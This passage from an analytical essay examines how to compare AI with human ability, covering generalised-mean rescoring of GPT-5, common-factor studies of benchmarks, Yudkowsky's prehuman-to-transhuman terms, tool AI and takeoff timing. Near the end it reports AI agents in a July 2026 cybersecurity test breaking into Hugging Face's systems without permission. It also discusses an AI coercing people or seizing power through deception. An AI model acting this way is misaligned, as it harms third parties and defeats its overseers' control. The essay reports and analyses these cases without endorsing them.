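Fourati objects that an average lets strong abilities hide weak ones. He proposes to re-score the same ten abilities with a family of averages called generalised means:

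Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which lets strengths compensate even less. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the weakest score. Fourati's measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

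| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7 | 24 |

He starts from 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57, which makes little difference. His re-scoring cuts GPT-5's result by more than half.

The size of the cut depends heavily on how Fourati treats a zero. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so he replaces it with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39 instead of 16. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell those two values apart, and the choice between them doesn't reflect GPT-5's abilities.

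For the same reason, a small improvement in the missing ability greatly raises the geometric mean. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 for memory storage and is otherwise no better. Its ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61, and its geometric mean from 16 to 55. Someone tracking only the geometric mean might report a sudden leap towards AGI from a change that barely moves the ordinary average.

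Fourati also applied his measure to the 17 benchmarks in Google's report. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67, about five points below its ordinary average of 72. This penalty is much smaller than GPT-5's, largely because none of Gemini's 17 scores is zero and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model remembers information from a week earlier. The measure can penalize a missing ability only if one of the benchmarks tests for it.

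Fourati supports his figure of 24 by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, much closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles test one kind of reasoning and a percentage of puzzles solved is not in the same unit as a percentage of human ability. Models have since improved greatly on the puzzles, but that does not show whether their memory also improved.

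He argues that even 24 is probably too high, because the ten scores are themselves averages. GPT-5 got 70 per cent for reasoning despite scoring zero on adaptation, one of the five parts of reasoning. A weighted geometric mean of those parts gives 19, and an unweighted one gives 5. But the same method would be harsh on people, because almost everyone would score zero on something if testers divided abilities finely enough. Musical judgment, for example, is one of the five parts of auditory processing, so a person who cannot tell which of two notes is higher could score almost nothing for that ability despite following every conversation perfectly.

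Fourati is right that a single average hides the most useful fact about GPT-5, its lack of lasting memory. His measure shows that something is badly wrong, but readers need the profile to see what it is.

### The case for one number

The best defence of a single number is that abilities tend to be correlated, as they are in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain the correlation in people. If abilities are correlated in the same way across machines, most rules for combining them will rank machines in the same order, so the choice of rule will seldom matter.

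Researchers test this by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. This sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in batteries of human tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to language models, treating each model like a person taking the tests. His data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, with many gaps.

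For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. In a set of eight benchmarks, every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Krakauer also cites Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of 591 models, in which a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

With eight abilities correlated at 0.82, the bell-curve calculation gives roughly an even chance that one of two random profiles scores higher than the other on all eight. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. The correlation therefore removes much of the disagreement between rules, at least for these benchmarks, but about half the pairs still have no undisputed winner.

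The 90 per cent figure warrants caution for several reasons. Even with five completely unrelated tests, the first component would account for 20 per cent of the variance, so a short battery inflates the figure. Krakauer also notes that the models come from different years, with early ones bad at everything and later ones good at everything. A correlation across several years of progress may be a poor guide to models released in the same month. Companies also train their models on much the same internet text and aim to do well on known benchmarks.

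The five benchmarks also cover a narrow range. They test general knowledge, school mathematics, harder mathematics, programming and science, and a model can take all of them in writing. None would have exposed GPT-5's inability to remember a conversation from the day before. A high correlation among scores on written exams is no evidence that memory, hearing or physical skill improves with those scores.

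The pattern may also be weakening. On a battery of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64 per cent among models released after September 2024, when companies began selling systems that reason at length before answering. He thinks a second factor may separate models that are good at long searches for a solution from models that are good at recalling facts. But the later figure comes from only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component had to account for at least a third of the variance. Krakauer accepts that he cannot confirm the split statistically.

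The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a common factor from the start. It gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. It fits these numbers to the known scores, so models that share no benchmark can still be compared on one scale. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150, Gemini 3 Pro at about 153 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at about 162. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored less than one point higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error.

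This is a sensible way to follow progress when benchmarks keep going out of date. But the scale has no natural zero or unit, and it compares models with other models, so a score of 162 does not by itself put a model above or below a person.

### Recent evidence of unevenness

Individual models can differ greatly even when their scores share a strong common factor. In Google's 17-benchmark comparison, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were almost level on a mathematics contest, at 95 and 94 per cent, but scored 72.7 and 3.5 per cent on a test of finding things on a computer screen.

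*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, most of them released in September or October 2026, on several aspects of teamwork. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, 82.2, but models with similar overall scores sometimes had very different strengths. If models' strengths differ this much within teamwork, a single score for everything a model does probably leaves out even larger differences.

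Reports of unevenness can also mislead. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists scores of 100 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, 59.3 on realistic office tasks and 41.4 on automating workflows with many steps. Because the tests differ in difficulty, a lower score is not necessarily a weakness. If skilled people averaged 30 per cent on the workflow test, 41.4 would be one of Astra's strengths. Testers can call a profile uneven in human terms only after giving people the same tests. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are better evidence here because both judge AI against professionals' work, and they gave the same models very different results.

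### Where humans would fall on the scale

Even if one common factor explained all the differences among models, it might not give humans a place on the same scale. Imagine four models tested on mathematics and on running errands. The first scores 20 and 10, the second 40 and 20, the third 60 and 30, and the fourth 80 and 40. One factor accounts for all the differences in these scores, and either test is enough to rank the models.

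Now a person takes both tests and scores 30 in mathematics and 70 in errands. The mathematics score places the person halfway between the first and second models, but the errands score places them far beyond the fourth, where a seventh model would be if the series continued. The four models' results can't determine which position to use, because the correlation only describes how models differ from one another, not how a person differs from them.

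Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes a similar point about AI alone. A factor model summarises the scores of one stated population of systems. Before using it to compare different families of AI models, researchers need separate evidence that the test questions measure the same thing in each family. Comparing AI models with humans is a bigger step, so it should need at least as much evidence.

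Some evidence suggests that the questions do not mean the same thing for models as for people. Khoja and Hiscott discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. Models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures, but when they received the same puzzles as text, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In another test, an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance dropped sharply. Khoja and Hiscott expect that a person would hardly notice the change.

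If a person scores low on Raven's matrices, a psychologist can reasonably predict that the person will also struggle with a written logic test. The same prediction would be wrong for a model that reasons well but processes images poorly.

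## Prehuman, tool-level, infrahuman, near-human and human-similar AI

Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary calls human-equivalence "ambiguous and arguable" and names stages around that threshold: prehuman, infrahuman, near-human and transhuman AI. A year later he revised some of these terms and argued that the human level is a poor unit for measuring other kinds of mind. He later replaced most of the terms.

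### The 2001 glossary

The entries for prehuman and infrahuman AI both begin by describing an AI "of below-human ability and intelligence". The terms differ only in how people usually use them.

| Term | Level | Maturity | Missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prehuman | below human | usually infantlike or tool-level, sometimes fairly mature | may have only one part of cognition, or lack key parts |
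| Infrahuman | below human and not close to it | usually fairly mature | none named; capable of general cognition |
| Near-human | slightly above or below human, or a mixture | not stated | none named, but some abilities may be below human |
| Transhuman | substantially above human | not stated | none named |

"Tool-level" appears in the first two entries but has no entry of its own, and "human-similar" is not in the glossary at all.

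These terms work for a system that is about equally good at everything, but GPT-5's abilities are so uneven that it fits three of them. It is prehuman because it scored zero for storing new memories and so lacks a key part of cognition. It is arguably infrahuman because it can discuss almost any subject but scored only 57 per cent overall. It is also near-human because it has more knowledge than any person but retains less from one session to the next.

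Near-human is the only one of the four terms that explicitly allows for a mixture of abilities above and below human level. That alone would include a pocket calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at everything else. But Yudkowsky added that near-human AI can deal with people as "game-theoretical equals", which a calculator cannot. Two equals in this sense can bargain, bluff and break promises, and each has to allow for the other doing the same. This condition avoids the need to average an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Its weakness is that the outcome of a negotiation depends on circumstances as well as ability. For example, a poor negotiator who owns the only well in a village may get better terms than a brilliant one who needs water.

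The definition of transhuman AI is ambiguous because it depends on which human the AI is compared with. Yudkowsky called transhumanity weak if the gap in intelligence is about as large as the one between Einstein and the average person, and strong if it is like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. An AI that exceeds the average person by as much as Einstein did is only as intelligent as Einstein, so it is weakly transhuman compared with most people but human-level compared with the most intelligent.

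Yudkowsky also passed on a suggestion, whose author he could not remember, for defining the higher levels numerically. A transhuman mind would have three or four times the computing or cognitive capacity of a human, and a superintelligence a hundred or a thousand times. This treats computing power and cognitive ability as interchangeable, and even the brain's computing power is very uncertain. His glossary puts it at about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's estimate. A computer that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would therefore be transhuman by Moravec's estimate, but would have only 0.4 per cent of a human's capacity by Yudkowsky's.

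### The levels of 2002

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is a chapter about how minds are organised and how someone might build a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and improve itself. It defines tool-level AI and lists three levels of overall intelligence.

A tool-level AI either behaves as programmers directly specify or learns in a single domain using methods they chose in advance. A prehuman AI has a working mind of a sort, with some recognisable parts and some mind-like behaviour, but its intelligence is not a significant subset of human intelligence. In Yudkowsky's example of the boundary between these two levels, a toaster oven is not a "prehuman chef", but a general kitchen robot might be. An infrahuman AI has intelligence of the same basic character as a human's but substantially inferior overall, though it may excel in a few domains where its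 senses or hardware give it an advantage.

Yudkowsky classed tool-level AI as a kind of prehuman AI in 2001, but as a separate, lower stage in 2002. He thought the tool level was highly overrated as a step towards more complex AI. If he was right, someone could improve a chess program for years without getting closer to a prehuman mind.

The revised definitions also depend more on resemblance to people. GPT-5 counts as prehuman under the 2001 entry because it has no lasting memory, but probably not under the 2002 definition, because reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge surely make up a significant subset of human intelligence. Calling it infrahuman, however, requires judging whether its intelligence has the same basic character as a person's, and it is far from clear how to do that.

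Yudkowsky suggested that a worthwhile test of infrahumanity is whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind on the other end. ELIZA shows the weakness of this test. It is clearly tool-level AI because its programmer wrote its rules by hand, but interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment still picked it as the human over a real person 23 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky also required an infrahuman AI to have, or be able to learn, at least a primitive ability to communicate with other minds and form an idea of them. This requirement rules out ELIZA and is a better test because it doesn't depend on how easily people are fooled.

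Some of the chapter's other scales hardly mention humans. One ranks an AI by how well it understands its own code, so a tester could apply it without testing any people. In the first stage, the AI can only make a program run faster without changing its method, as an optimizing compiler does. In the second, it can recognise that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose. In the third, it can invent and test new methods, though not necessarily good ones. In the fourth, it can trace how a piece of its own code contributes to intelligence, and can add a new process that contributes in a different way.

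Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, had already taken the same approach to the first steps of building an AI. GISAI is short for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, his longer plan from that year. The first milestone is getting the parts to work in isolation, and the second is getting them to work together to produce one thought that the programmers have choreographed.

Such milestones are useful to an engineer, but they don't help much in judging whether a machine could take over a job. They also apply only to a particular design. A language model that learned its abilities from text might never go through a stage in which separately tested parts work together to produce a single thought.

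### Tool-level AI and tool AI

"Tool-level AI" is easy to confuse with "tool AI", a term that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012. He contrasted tools with agents. If someone wants to go home, a tool AI displays the best route, while an agent drives them there. He thought tools would be safer because people could check a plan before carrying it out, for example to make sure that a proposed cure for cancer would not work by killing the patients.

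Whether a system is a tool AI therefore depends on what it does with its plans, and whether it is tool-level depends on how far it has developed. A program that turns on the heating when a room is too cold is tool-level, because a programmer specified exactly what it does. But it acts without asking anyone, so it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A system that could plan better than any human but only displayed its plans would be a tool AI far above the tool level.

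Tool AI and tool-level AI also raise different worries. Critics of tool AI pointed out that giving an answer is itself an action. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, may lead the bank's customers to withdraw their money, which makes the forecast come true. A system that chooses its forecasts for their accuracy and can predict how readers will react has an incentive to choose self-fulfilling ones. Defenders replied that this would happen only in a system designed in a particular way, since a tool can work out its answer without considering the effect of announcing it. The critics also noted that anyone could turn a planning tool into an agent by replacing the instruction to display the plan with one to execute it. The worry about self-fulfilling forecasts hardly arises for tool-level AI, which is too limited to predict its readers' reactions.

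### Why the human is a special case

The 2002 list of levels stops at infrahuman AI. Yudkowsky deliberately left out human-equivalence, and explained why in the chapter's discussion of "anthropocentrism", the habit of treating humans as the centre or standard of everything.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with how the human mind evolved. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless when it appears, so it can hardly ever make two changes that help together but do harm separately. His example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" of DNA stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Several words are therefore redundant, and reassigning one could make new proteins possible. But in a complex organism, this would break almost everything that already used the word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

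Yudkowsky thought the mind had developed under the same restriction, with deliberate thought coming last, on top of much older animal abilities that had not evolved to work with it. He estimated that modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, long enough to adjust the older abilities but not to rebuild them.

Engineers can plan coordinated changes, and they work with different materials. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, but the trillions of connections between neurons work in parallel. A computer chip does far less at once but takes billions of steps a second. An AI can also get more hardware. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the prefrontal part of the brain grew sixfold, relative to what is normal for a primate, over five million years of human evolution. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, which takes 3.9 years for computers that double in power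 every 18 months.

A mind with such a different origin should find different things easy. Yudkowsky expected programming to be an example. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have no sense that lets them perceive code as directly as they see shapes. An AI with such a sense might overtake people at programming before it reached their level in general. Current models are much better at programming than at some other skilled work, as he broadly predicted, but they got there largely by training on text and practising, not through the specially designed sense for code that he had envisaged.

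He then asked why human intelligence seems like such an important level. He argued that people see it all around them because humans were the first species clever enough to study the question, and that this is no evidence that minds become hard to improve at this level. If intelligence has basic limits, it would be an "astonishing coincidence" for them to fall exactly where humans are. An AI could remain at the human level for long only if every way of improving it were blocked there. He concluded that human-equivalent AI is a "chimera", both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid, whereas infrahuman and transhuman AI could each last.

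The argument contains two independent claims. The first is that an AI will not have a human balance of abilities, and the second is that it will not stay at the human level for long. A machine could have an inhuman balance of abilities and still make no progress for fifty years. The first claim has held up very well.

The second rests on the supposed coincidence, and the case for a coincidence is weaker for language models than for the AI Yudkowsky had in mind. A language model gets much of its information about a task from text written by people who have done it. If its progress slowed near the level of the best of them, the training material would explain why, so the slowdown would not be a coincidence. A program that learns chess by playing against itself has no such connection to human ability. Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so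 the connection may be weakening.

It is also not a serious fault for a unit to come from a special case. Horsepower is a good unit, even though horses are not central to the physics of engines, because power is a single quantity. The main problem with using humans as a unit for measuring AI is that a human combines many quantities. A less human-centred unit, such as the abilities of an octopus or of an average of all known animals, would have the same problem.

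### How long near-human AI would last

The glossary adds that under a hard takeoff, near-human AIs would exist "very briefly, if at all". Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as a mind going from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence within days or hours.

The statement holds only for hard takeoffs that start at the prehuman level. For those it is true almost by definition, because a mind that crosses the whole range in a few days cannot spend years in the middle of it. But the definition of a hard takeoff also allows one to start from human-equivalence, and near-human AI might then have existed for decades before the takeoff began.

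Three years earlier, in *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) had worked out how an AI could get stuck. He was replying to philosopher Max More, who was sure human-level AI would arrive but doubted it would lead immediately to something far more intelligent. Yudkowsky distinguished two meanings of "human-equivalent". An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy, so he considered it well past human-equivalence. An AI with only some human abilities might use speed and accuracy to make up for the missing ones, and perform about as well as a human overall.

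The second kind of AI could stall. Yudkowsky explains this using three quantities: the AI's intelligence, its computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. More intelligence lets the AI improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

If very good programmers reach human-equivalent ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power, the AI may be unable to make its code more efficient. Without extra computing power, it will then not improve. Yudkowsky thought this stall could last through two or three further doublings of computing power, or three to four and a half years at 18 months per doubling. He gave ten years as the upper limit.

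Suppose instead that the programmers are clumsy and their first version needs a hundred times the brain's computing power. If the AI then learns to be as efficient as the brain, it needs only 1 per cent of its hardware to match its old level of intelligence and can use the other 99 per cent to exceed it. An AI built by worse programmers would therefore pass the human level faster once it started improving. Yudkowsky expected something closer to this second case, with a bottleneck below the human level followed by a sudden rise past it.

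In 1998 he also seriously considered the idea that human-level intelligence might be a bottleneck for every kind of mind, since all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence. He rejected it because the human brain does not redesign itself, which makes it a poor guide to an AI that does. Four years later he dismissed the idea as a coincidence.

Uneven abilities complicate all of this, because they lengthen the time an AI spends partly above and partly below the human level. Suppose that every ability doubles in time d, and that the strongest ability, measured against a human's, is k times the weakest. The time between the first ability reaching the human level and the last one doing so is

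d × log₂ k

For the system that scored 180, 120 and 40, k is 4.5 and the mixed period lasts about 2.2 doublings. For that period to fit into a week, the system's abilities would have to double about every three days. If k is 1,000, the mixed period lasts ten doublings. Yudkowsky's two expectations are therefore in tension, because the less an AI's balance of abilities resembles a human's, the longer it will count as near-human in the mixed sense, and only very fast improvement can make the period brief.

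GPT-5 had a mixture of superhuman and very weak abilities when it came out in August 2025, and the models in METR's November 2026 update were still uneven. If such a mixture is enough to make an AI near-human, near-human AI has existed for at least fifteen months.

That is consistent with the glossary, since there has been no hard takeoff. But it counts against the 2002 claim that there was no reason to expect AI to spend an extended period in the human range, although fifteen months is long only compared with days or hours. Yudkowsky could also reply that these models are still infrahuman because of what they lack, in which case the near-human period may not have begun. Both readings are possible because the definition of "near-human" doesn't include a rule for combining abilities.

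### Terms for generality

Other writers replaced the human standard with generality. Yudkowsky wrote his 2002 chapter for a book edited by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. When he announced the draft, the book's planned title was *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, but it came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel and Pennachin contrasted AGI with narrow AI, which handles a particular kind of task, so the term describes a system's breadth.

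Peter Voss, another contributor, argued in *Essentials of general intelligence* that generality is a matter of degree. His range runs from animals with genetically fixed responses, which cannot adapt at all, through animals that can learn a good deal, such as dogs, to self-aware humans. On this view, a machine that could learn as many different things as a dog would be fairly general but still far below the human level.

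Voss's scale improves on "human-level AI" because it has a name for a machine that is broad but weak. It also helps with the opposite case, a chess program that is far above the human level but has no breadth. However, the scale still has humans at the top, and a tester measuring how adaptable a system is would have to decide which new tasks count.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's charter and *A Definition of AGI* both define AGI by comparison with humans. Goertzel and Pennachin used the term for breadth, but it now usually refers to breadth and a human level together.

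### Terms for likeness

"Human-similar" is the vaguest of the early terms. Neither the 2001 glossary nor the three levels of 2002 include it. Its literal meaning is an AI comparable to humans but not necessarily equal to them, and "comparable" could refer to how well the AI performs or to how it thinks. A chess program that wins half its games against a club player is similar in performance, though it searches millions of positions to do it. A program that reproduced a four-year-old's mistakes in arithmetic would be similar in how it thinks, but much worse at arithmetic than an adult.

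In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall used different words, formed from Greek prefixes, for these two kinds of similarity. Four describe level. Hypohuman AI is below the human range, diahuman AI is passing through it, epihuman AI is somewhat above it, and hyperhuman AI is far beyond it. The other two describe kind. Parahuman AI is built to be like people and work alongside them, and allohuman AI is different from them.

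A single system can have one label for its level and another for its similarity to humans. A robot pet that responds to moods much as a person would, but cannot hold a conversation, could be both hypohuman and parahuman. "Diahuman" is a better word than "human-equivalent" for a system in the middle of the human range, because it implies a range that takes time to cross. Hall's terms for level don't specify how to classify a system that is hypohuman at some tasks and hyperhuman at others.

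*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI as systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below humans in other areas. Schneider counts savant AI as one of two kinds of "hyperintelligent" AI. The other is superintelligence, which exceeds humans in virtually every domain that matters. She uses the idea to criticise the common assumption that AI will move in a line from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence.

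An AI with very high scores on some abilities and very low scores on others is thus near-human in Yudkowsky's 2001 sense and hyperintelligent in Schneider's. Her label seems less misleading, since few people who heard "near-human" would picture such a system. But "savant" does not specify which abilities are superhuman, which is what anyone using or regulating the system most needs to know.

### Ranking one domain at a time

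Yudkowsky later dropped the overall level and ranked AI separately in each domain. He compared the AI specifically with the people who program or operate it, because he wanted to know when it might surprise or defeat them. Most of his examples are from chess.

| Rank | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing its operators cannot | chess in 1966, against a master |
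| Infrahuman | clearly weaker, but makes some surprising moves | chess in 1986 |
| Par-human | sometimes wins and sometimes loses | a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | as good as exceptionally competent people | chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | always wins | chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice no longer improves its play | chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | wins by a huge margin or in ways people do not understand | Go in 2017, the first signs |
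| Optimal | nothing could do better | draughts in 2007 |

The ranks do not always come in this order. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn to play perfectly, so optimal play is not superhuman. In a complicated game, an AI could be strongly superhuman in most positions and still make occasional mistakes that a human master would notice, so it would not be efficient.

Ranking an AI within a single domain removes most of the difficulty of combining scores if the domain is narrow, like chess. Office work is so broad that ranking an AI in it still requires combining different abilities. The same models matched professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so they would be par-human or better at the first kind of work and infrahuman at the second.

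Using operators as the reference human also has a drawback, because a program's classification then depends on who runs it. A chess program rated 1500 is superhuman when a beginner runs it and infrahuman when a professional does. That makes sense for judging whether an operator can supervise the program, but not for tracking progress in AI over time.

The rank "efficient", the most original of the eight, depends on whether people can add anything to the AI's work rather than on whether the AI beats them. A team of a human and a chess program used to beat the program alone, even after programs had overtaken the best human players. An employer could apply the same test to an AI's report by checking whether a professional's corrections improve it. A system could do better work than the average professional and still fail this test, because even a weaker colleague may catch its mistakes.

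The four choices in a claim of human-equivalence show how much each set of terms leaves open.

| Terms | Which humans | Which abilities | Under what conditions | Combined how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 glossary | humans in general | general cognition, not listed | not stated | not stated |
| 2002 levels | humans in general | those typical of a human mind | conversation, in one test | "overall" |
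| Hall's levels | the human range | not listed | not stated | not stated |
| Generality (Voss) | humans as the top of the scale | learning new tasks | varied surroundings | not stated |
| Ranking by domain | the AI's programmers or operators | one domain | not stated | hardly needed if the domain is narrow |

None of these definitions limits how much money or time the AI may use. An AI that needs a month of computing to match its operator therefore counts as par-human, even though it would be useless in an emergency.

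### What became of the terms

Yudkowsky's later ranking keeps "infrahuman", drops "prehuman", and replaces "near-human" with "par-human", which is narrower because it refers to results in a single domain. He advised against "human-equivalent" because it suggests an AI about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which he thought unlikely. He also advised against "human-level AI", partly because people tend to interrupt discussions that use it to point out that AI will not have a human balance of abilities.

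Few people followed this advice. The *Seed AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that starts with "sub-minimal" intelligence and may become human-equivalent or even "trans-human". The entry keeps "human-equivalent", the term he rejected, and uses "sub-minimal" for the stages he had called prehuman and infrahuman. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale has a "Superhuman" level but names lower levels with ordinary words for skill, such as "Competent" and "Expert".

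The older terms probably failed to spread because they subdivide the stage before human equivalence, which matters least to most people. An investor or a legislator wants to know when AI will do a given job as well as a person, and whether a system below that level is infantlike or fairly mature makes little practical difference to them. The distinction mattered to Yudkowsky because he was planning to build a mind in stages and needed terms for the early ones.

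"Human-equivalent" is still well suited to one use, describing copies of scanned human brains run on computers. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy based on such copies, and Yudkowsky himself later described their output as human-equivalent labour. A copy would start with the same balance of abilities as the person scanned, so nobody would have to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. If it ran at ten times normal speed, it could do ten days' work in one, and its employer could count it as ten workers for any job that one person could do alone.

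## Whether anything changes at the human level

People usually care about the human level because of what they expect to happen there, such as a sudden acceleration of AI research, mass unemployment or a struggle for control. A definition of human-level AI is useful for anticipating these changes only if they come at about the time a system meets it.

### An AI equal to its builders

The best argument that something changes at the human level concerns AI research. A reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil wrote that sudden impacts will follow when a system becomes as good at designing and building language models as its human builders. Such a system could help make a better one, which could help make one better still. A chess program that plays as well as its programmers has no such effect.

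The abilities that matter here are writing code, designing experiments and judging which results to pursue. An AI can be bad at everything else and still speed up research. Suppose that AI takes over a share a of the time research takes, and does that part s times as fast as people. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI cannot do limits how much it can speed up research. If AI works ten times as fast as people, research doubles in speed when AI does 56 per cent of the work and becomes five times as fast when it does 89 per cent. Research could therefore double in speed while AI still cannot do 44 per cent of a researcher's job.

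The acceleration could also come after AI reaches human level. If AI can do all the work but only at human speed, a and s are both 1, so the result is also 1. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that an AI that was only human-level would speed up progress no more than another human would. The acceleration comes from running many copies or running them fast.

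The formula assumes that people take as long as before to do their share of the work and that nothing else slows it down. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power may also become a tighter limit. The forum post suggests that an AI with poor judgement could make up for it by trying every promising idea and keeping what works, but this would use far more computing power than following a good researcher's guess.

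### An AI equal to a worker

An AI equal to a worker could replace one. Replacement also depends on cost and reliability, and the only abilities that matter are those the job requires. Jobs can disappear before AI matches any worker. If AI does 80 per cent of every clerk's work at a firm, and the amount of work stays the same, the firm may need only one clerk in five.

AI can also match people at a job long before it replaces them. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that economic effects depend on how quickly organisations adopt AI. Companies have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Some jobs also require society's permission. An AI that is good at designing large experiments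 on people still cannot replace a medical researcher if society will not let it run them.

Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, disagree about how much of this delay is unavoidable. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra asks whether AI could instead learn in areas where data are easy to collect and transfer the skill, which would make the delay in each new industry much shorter. AI's best score on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in under a year. This suggests that AI does not always need to learn slowly inside each business, although freelance projects come with a written brief, unlike most jobs.

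### An AI that can bargain with people

The near-human AI Yudkowsky describes could deal with people as "game-theoretical equals". To do so, it would need to understand what others want, plan ahead and remember what they promised. It would also need something to offer or withhold, which is not an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks, from power, the ability to change the environment.

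The forum post suggests that an AI might be able to negotiate with people or coerce them as soon as it can carry out cyberattacks by itself, even if it is still much worse than people at many other things. The main obstacle might be its lack of memory between sessions, but developers may be able to fix that with ordinary software.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control AI at any level of capability by limiting its power. An incident in July 2026 makes this look harder. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had given them that access, and they gained it with the skill OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor could call it a failure of design. But the design has to be strong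 enough to contain the system, so capability and power are less separate than they suggest.

Some people also expect a machine to deserve moral consideration once it reaches the human level. The forum post calls this the weakest of the supposed links, because people already give moral consideration to animals that can do very few human tasks.

### Why the proxy gets worse

The forum post's main argument is that "human-level" is only a proxy for the thresholds that matter, and that it becomes a worse proxy as those thresholds get closer. Suppose AI becomes able to automate AI research in 2030, most office work in 2035 and everything people do in 2045. A forecaster in 1985 who used the 2045 date for the automation of AI research would have expected it in 60 years instead of 45, an error of a third. Someone who does the same in 2028 will expect to have 17 years to prepare instead of two, which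 is more than eight times too long.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument about AGI. She compares the term to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away but not from inside. She proposes naming the milestone that is supposed to bring about the change, such as fully automated AI research, and explaining why it would.

A named milestone may still lack a good test. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes how researchers once used chess as a proxy for reasoning, until mechanical search proved enough to play it well. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the reliable memory and extended reasoning that a practising lawyer needs.

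The argument is also weaker for some dangers than for others. Automating AI research may take a fairly narrow set of skills, but seizing power from people would probably take programming, planning and deception together. The more abilities a danger requires, the better general human-equivalence works as a proxy for it.

### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the forum post and deny that AGI is a milestone of any kind. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They don't expect the arrival of AGI to be unmistakable or its effects to be immediate.

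They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious fault in each. A definition based on impact, such as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", describes the world rather than the system, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. A definition based on the system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands, is very hard to check. A definition based on behaviour usually relies on benchmarks, and developers can build systems that beat those without being useful. They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect.

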